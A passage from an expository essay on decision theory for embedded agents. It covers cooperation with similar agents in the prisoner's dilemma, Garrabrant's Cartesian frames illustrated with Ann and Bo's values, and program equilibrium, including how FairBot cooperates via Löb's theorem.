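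This changes what she does in the prisoner's dilemma. Take the earlier payoffs: 3 each if both cooperate, 2 each if neither does, and 1 for a lone cooperator against 4 for the other player. Suppose Ann gives a probability of s to Bo's running the same program as she does, in which case he will choose as she does. Otherwise his choice is independent of hers, and he cooperates with probability q. If her own choice tells her nothing about which kind of Bo she faces, the two options are worth

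$$\text{cooperate: }1+2\,[s+(1-s)q],\qquad \text{defect: }2+2(1-s)q.$$

The difference is 2s − 1, so she cooperates if s is above ½, regardless of q. A causal decision theorist counts only what an action causes, so she would treat Bo's choice as beyond her influence and defect even against an exact copy.

Ann also has a general reason to expect some likeness, because a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, and the prior gives more weight to short descriptions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, including any other agents. It doesn't follow that s is above ½ for any particular Bo.

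An outsider could easily mistake this reasoning for affection. Suppose another Ann cares about Bo with a regard weight of w and sees no connection between his choice and hers. If she cooperates, she loses 1 and he gains 2, so cooperating is worth 2w − 1 more to her than defecting. When w and s are both 0.6, both Anns cooperate. We can tell them apart by removing Bo's choice and letting each Ann decide whether to give up 1 so that he gains 2. The Ann who cares about him will do so, but the Ann who only thinks he resembles her will not.

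The theory's convergence theorem needs two assumptions. The first is a grain of truth, which here means that the agent gives the actual universe a positive probability. The second is that the agent gives every possible history a positive probability, so that it never has to evaluate an action at 0/0, as the agent in the five-and-ten problem did. An agent can satisfy the second assumption by including among its hypotheses a universe in which everything happens at random. Agents that satisfy both assumptions come arbitrarily close to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent plays a best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how much the others resemble it. Meulemans and colleagues supply the grain of truth with either reflective oracles or a new construction, a universal predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can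 consult.

Utility is still the discounted sum of rewards in the agent's percepts. It is tempting to replace the rewards with a utility function on universes, since Ann's universe has Bo in it. But for these purposes a universe is only a probability distribution over Ann's own actions and percepts. A Bo who shares her values and a perfect impostor would give her the same distribution, so they belong to the same universe. (Infra-Bayesian physicalism can separate them, because it asks which computations are running.)

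### Moving the line between agent and world

Even an agent that predicts its own actions has a fixed line between those actions and its percepts. Scott Garrabrant devised Cartesian frames, which let us choose where to draw that line. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) defines a frame as a table with a row for each option the agent has, a column for each option the environment has, and a possible world in each cell. Mathematicians had already studied such tables as Chu spaces. Here Ann is the agent, Bo is her environment, and each may adopt the other's values.

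| | Bo keeps his values | Bo adopts Ann's |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps her values** | World 1: she values truthfulness, he values the park | World 2: both value truthfulness |
| **Ann adopts Bo's** | World 3: both value the park | World 4: they have swapped |

Swapping the table's rows and columns makes Bo the agent and Ann his environment. A third frame treats the pair as one agent, with a row for each of the four worlds and a single column for the environment. All three frames contain the same four worlds.

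What an agent can bring about depends on the frame. Every row of Ann's table contains one world in which she and Bo share values and one in which they don't, so she can neither ensure that they share values nor prevent it. The same is true of Bo, but the pair can do either by choosing the right row.

We can also compare frames using maps called morphisms. A morphism maps the first agent's options to the second agent's, and the second environment's options back to the first environment's, so that matching choices lead to the same world. There is a morphism from Ann's frame to the pair's. If we match the pair's single column with "Bo keeps his values", the pair can reach World 1 or World 3, just as Ann can in that column. There is no morphism in the other direction, because each of the pair's rows leads to only one world, while the world that each of Ann's rows leads to depends on the column.

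Moving the line doesn't change how Ann ranks the worlds. If she gives World 2 a utility of 10, World 3 a utility of 6 and the others 0, these numbers stay the same in all three frames. This approach suits her preference better than Savage's theory does, because Bo's values are part of each world and Ann doesn't have to rank acts that lead to impossible consequences. The table contains only the worlds that some combination of choices produces.

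Cartesian frames allow an agent's utility to depend on another agent's utility function, but they don't explain how it should, so the numbers have to come from elsewhere. If Bo's utility for World 2 depends on Ann's and hers depends on his, the frame gives no rule for solving the two equations. In the bottom row, Ann has adopted Bo's values, so a modeller still has to decide whether the 6 for World 3 is her old judgement or her new one. Cartesian frames also don't provide a method for predicting which column Bo will choose.

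### Programs that read each other

In the open-source prisoner's dilemma, Ann and Bo each submit a program that can read the other's code before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could gain by replacing only their own. In the simplest cooperative equilibrium, both players submit the same program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) calls this program IsMeBot and points out how fragile it is. If Bo adds a harmless comment to his copy, Ann's copy defects.

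*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) studies modal agents, which decide based on what they can prove about each other's behaviour. The best known is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots seem bound to get stuck, since each needs a proof about the other before it acts.

Löb's theorem, the obstacle to trusting a successor, lets two copies of FairBot cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the derivation. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If there is a proof of P, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so P is true. The proof system can prove this implication from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Both copies find the proof and cooperate. Cooperation depends only on what can be proved about the programs'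 behaviour, so a stray comment in the code makes no difference.

Proofs also give Ann and the contrary Bo a definite outcome without any randomness. Let Ann run FairBot, and let Bo run a program that cooperates unless it can prove that Ann cooperates. If there were a proof that Bo cooperates, Ann would find it and cooperate, and the system could prove that she does. Bo would then find that proof and defect, and the system could prove this too, contradicting the first proof. So if the system is consistent, Ann finds no proof that Bo cooperates, and she defects. If the system also proves nothing false, there is no proof that Ann cooperates, so Bo cooperates.

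Here Bo cooperates and Ann doesn't, which breaks her original rule of cooperating exactly when he does. The circularity disappears only because "if I can prove that he cooperates" is a stricter condition than "if he cooperates". Using the reflective oracle also required loosening her rule, but by making her behaviour random.

FairBot checks what Bo's program does, not what Bo wants. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even if the programmer dislikes Ann and wrote it by mistake. If Bo shares all of Ann's values but his code is too complicated for FairBot to prove that it will cooperate, FairBot defects. A different program could search for a proof that Bo's code maximises the same utility function as Ann's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions related work by Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in which agents infer whether others have a similar utility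 function and use that similarity to achieve cooperation.

That would make Ann's conduct depend on Bo's values, but her utility still would not. Suppose she can choose between two partners who will both provably cooperate, and only one of them shares her values. The payoff table gives her 3 with either, so she is indifferent if she cares only about those payoffs. If she prefers the partner who shares her values, the table would have to be changed to give her a higher payoff with that partner.
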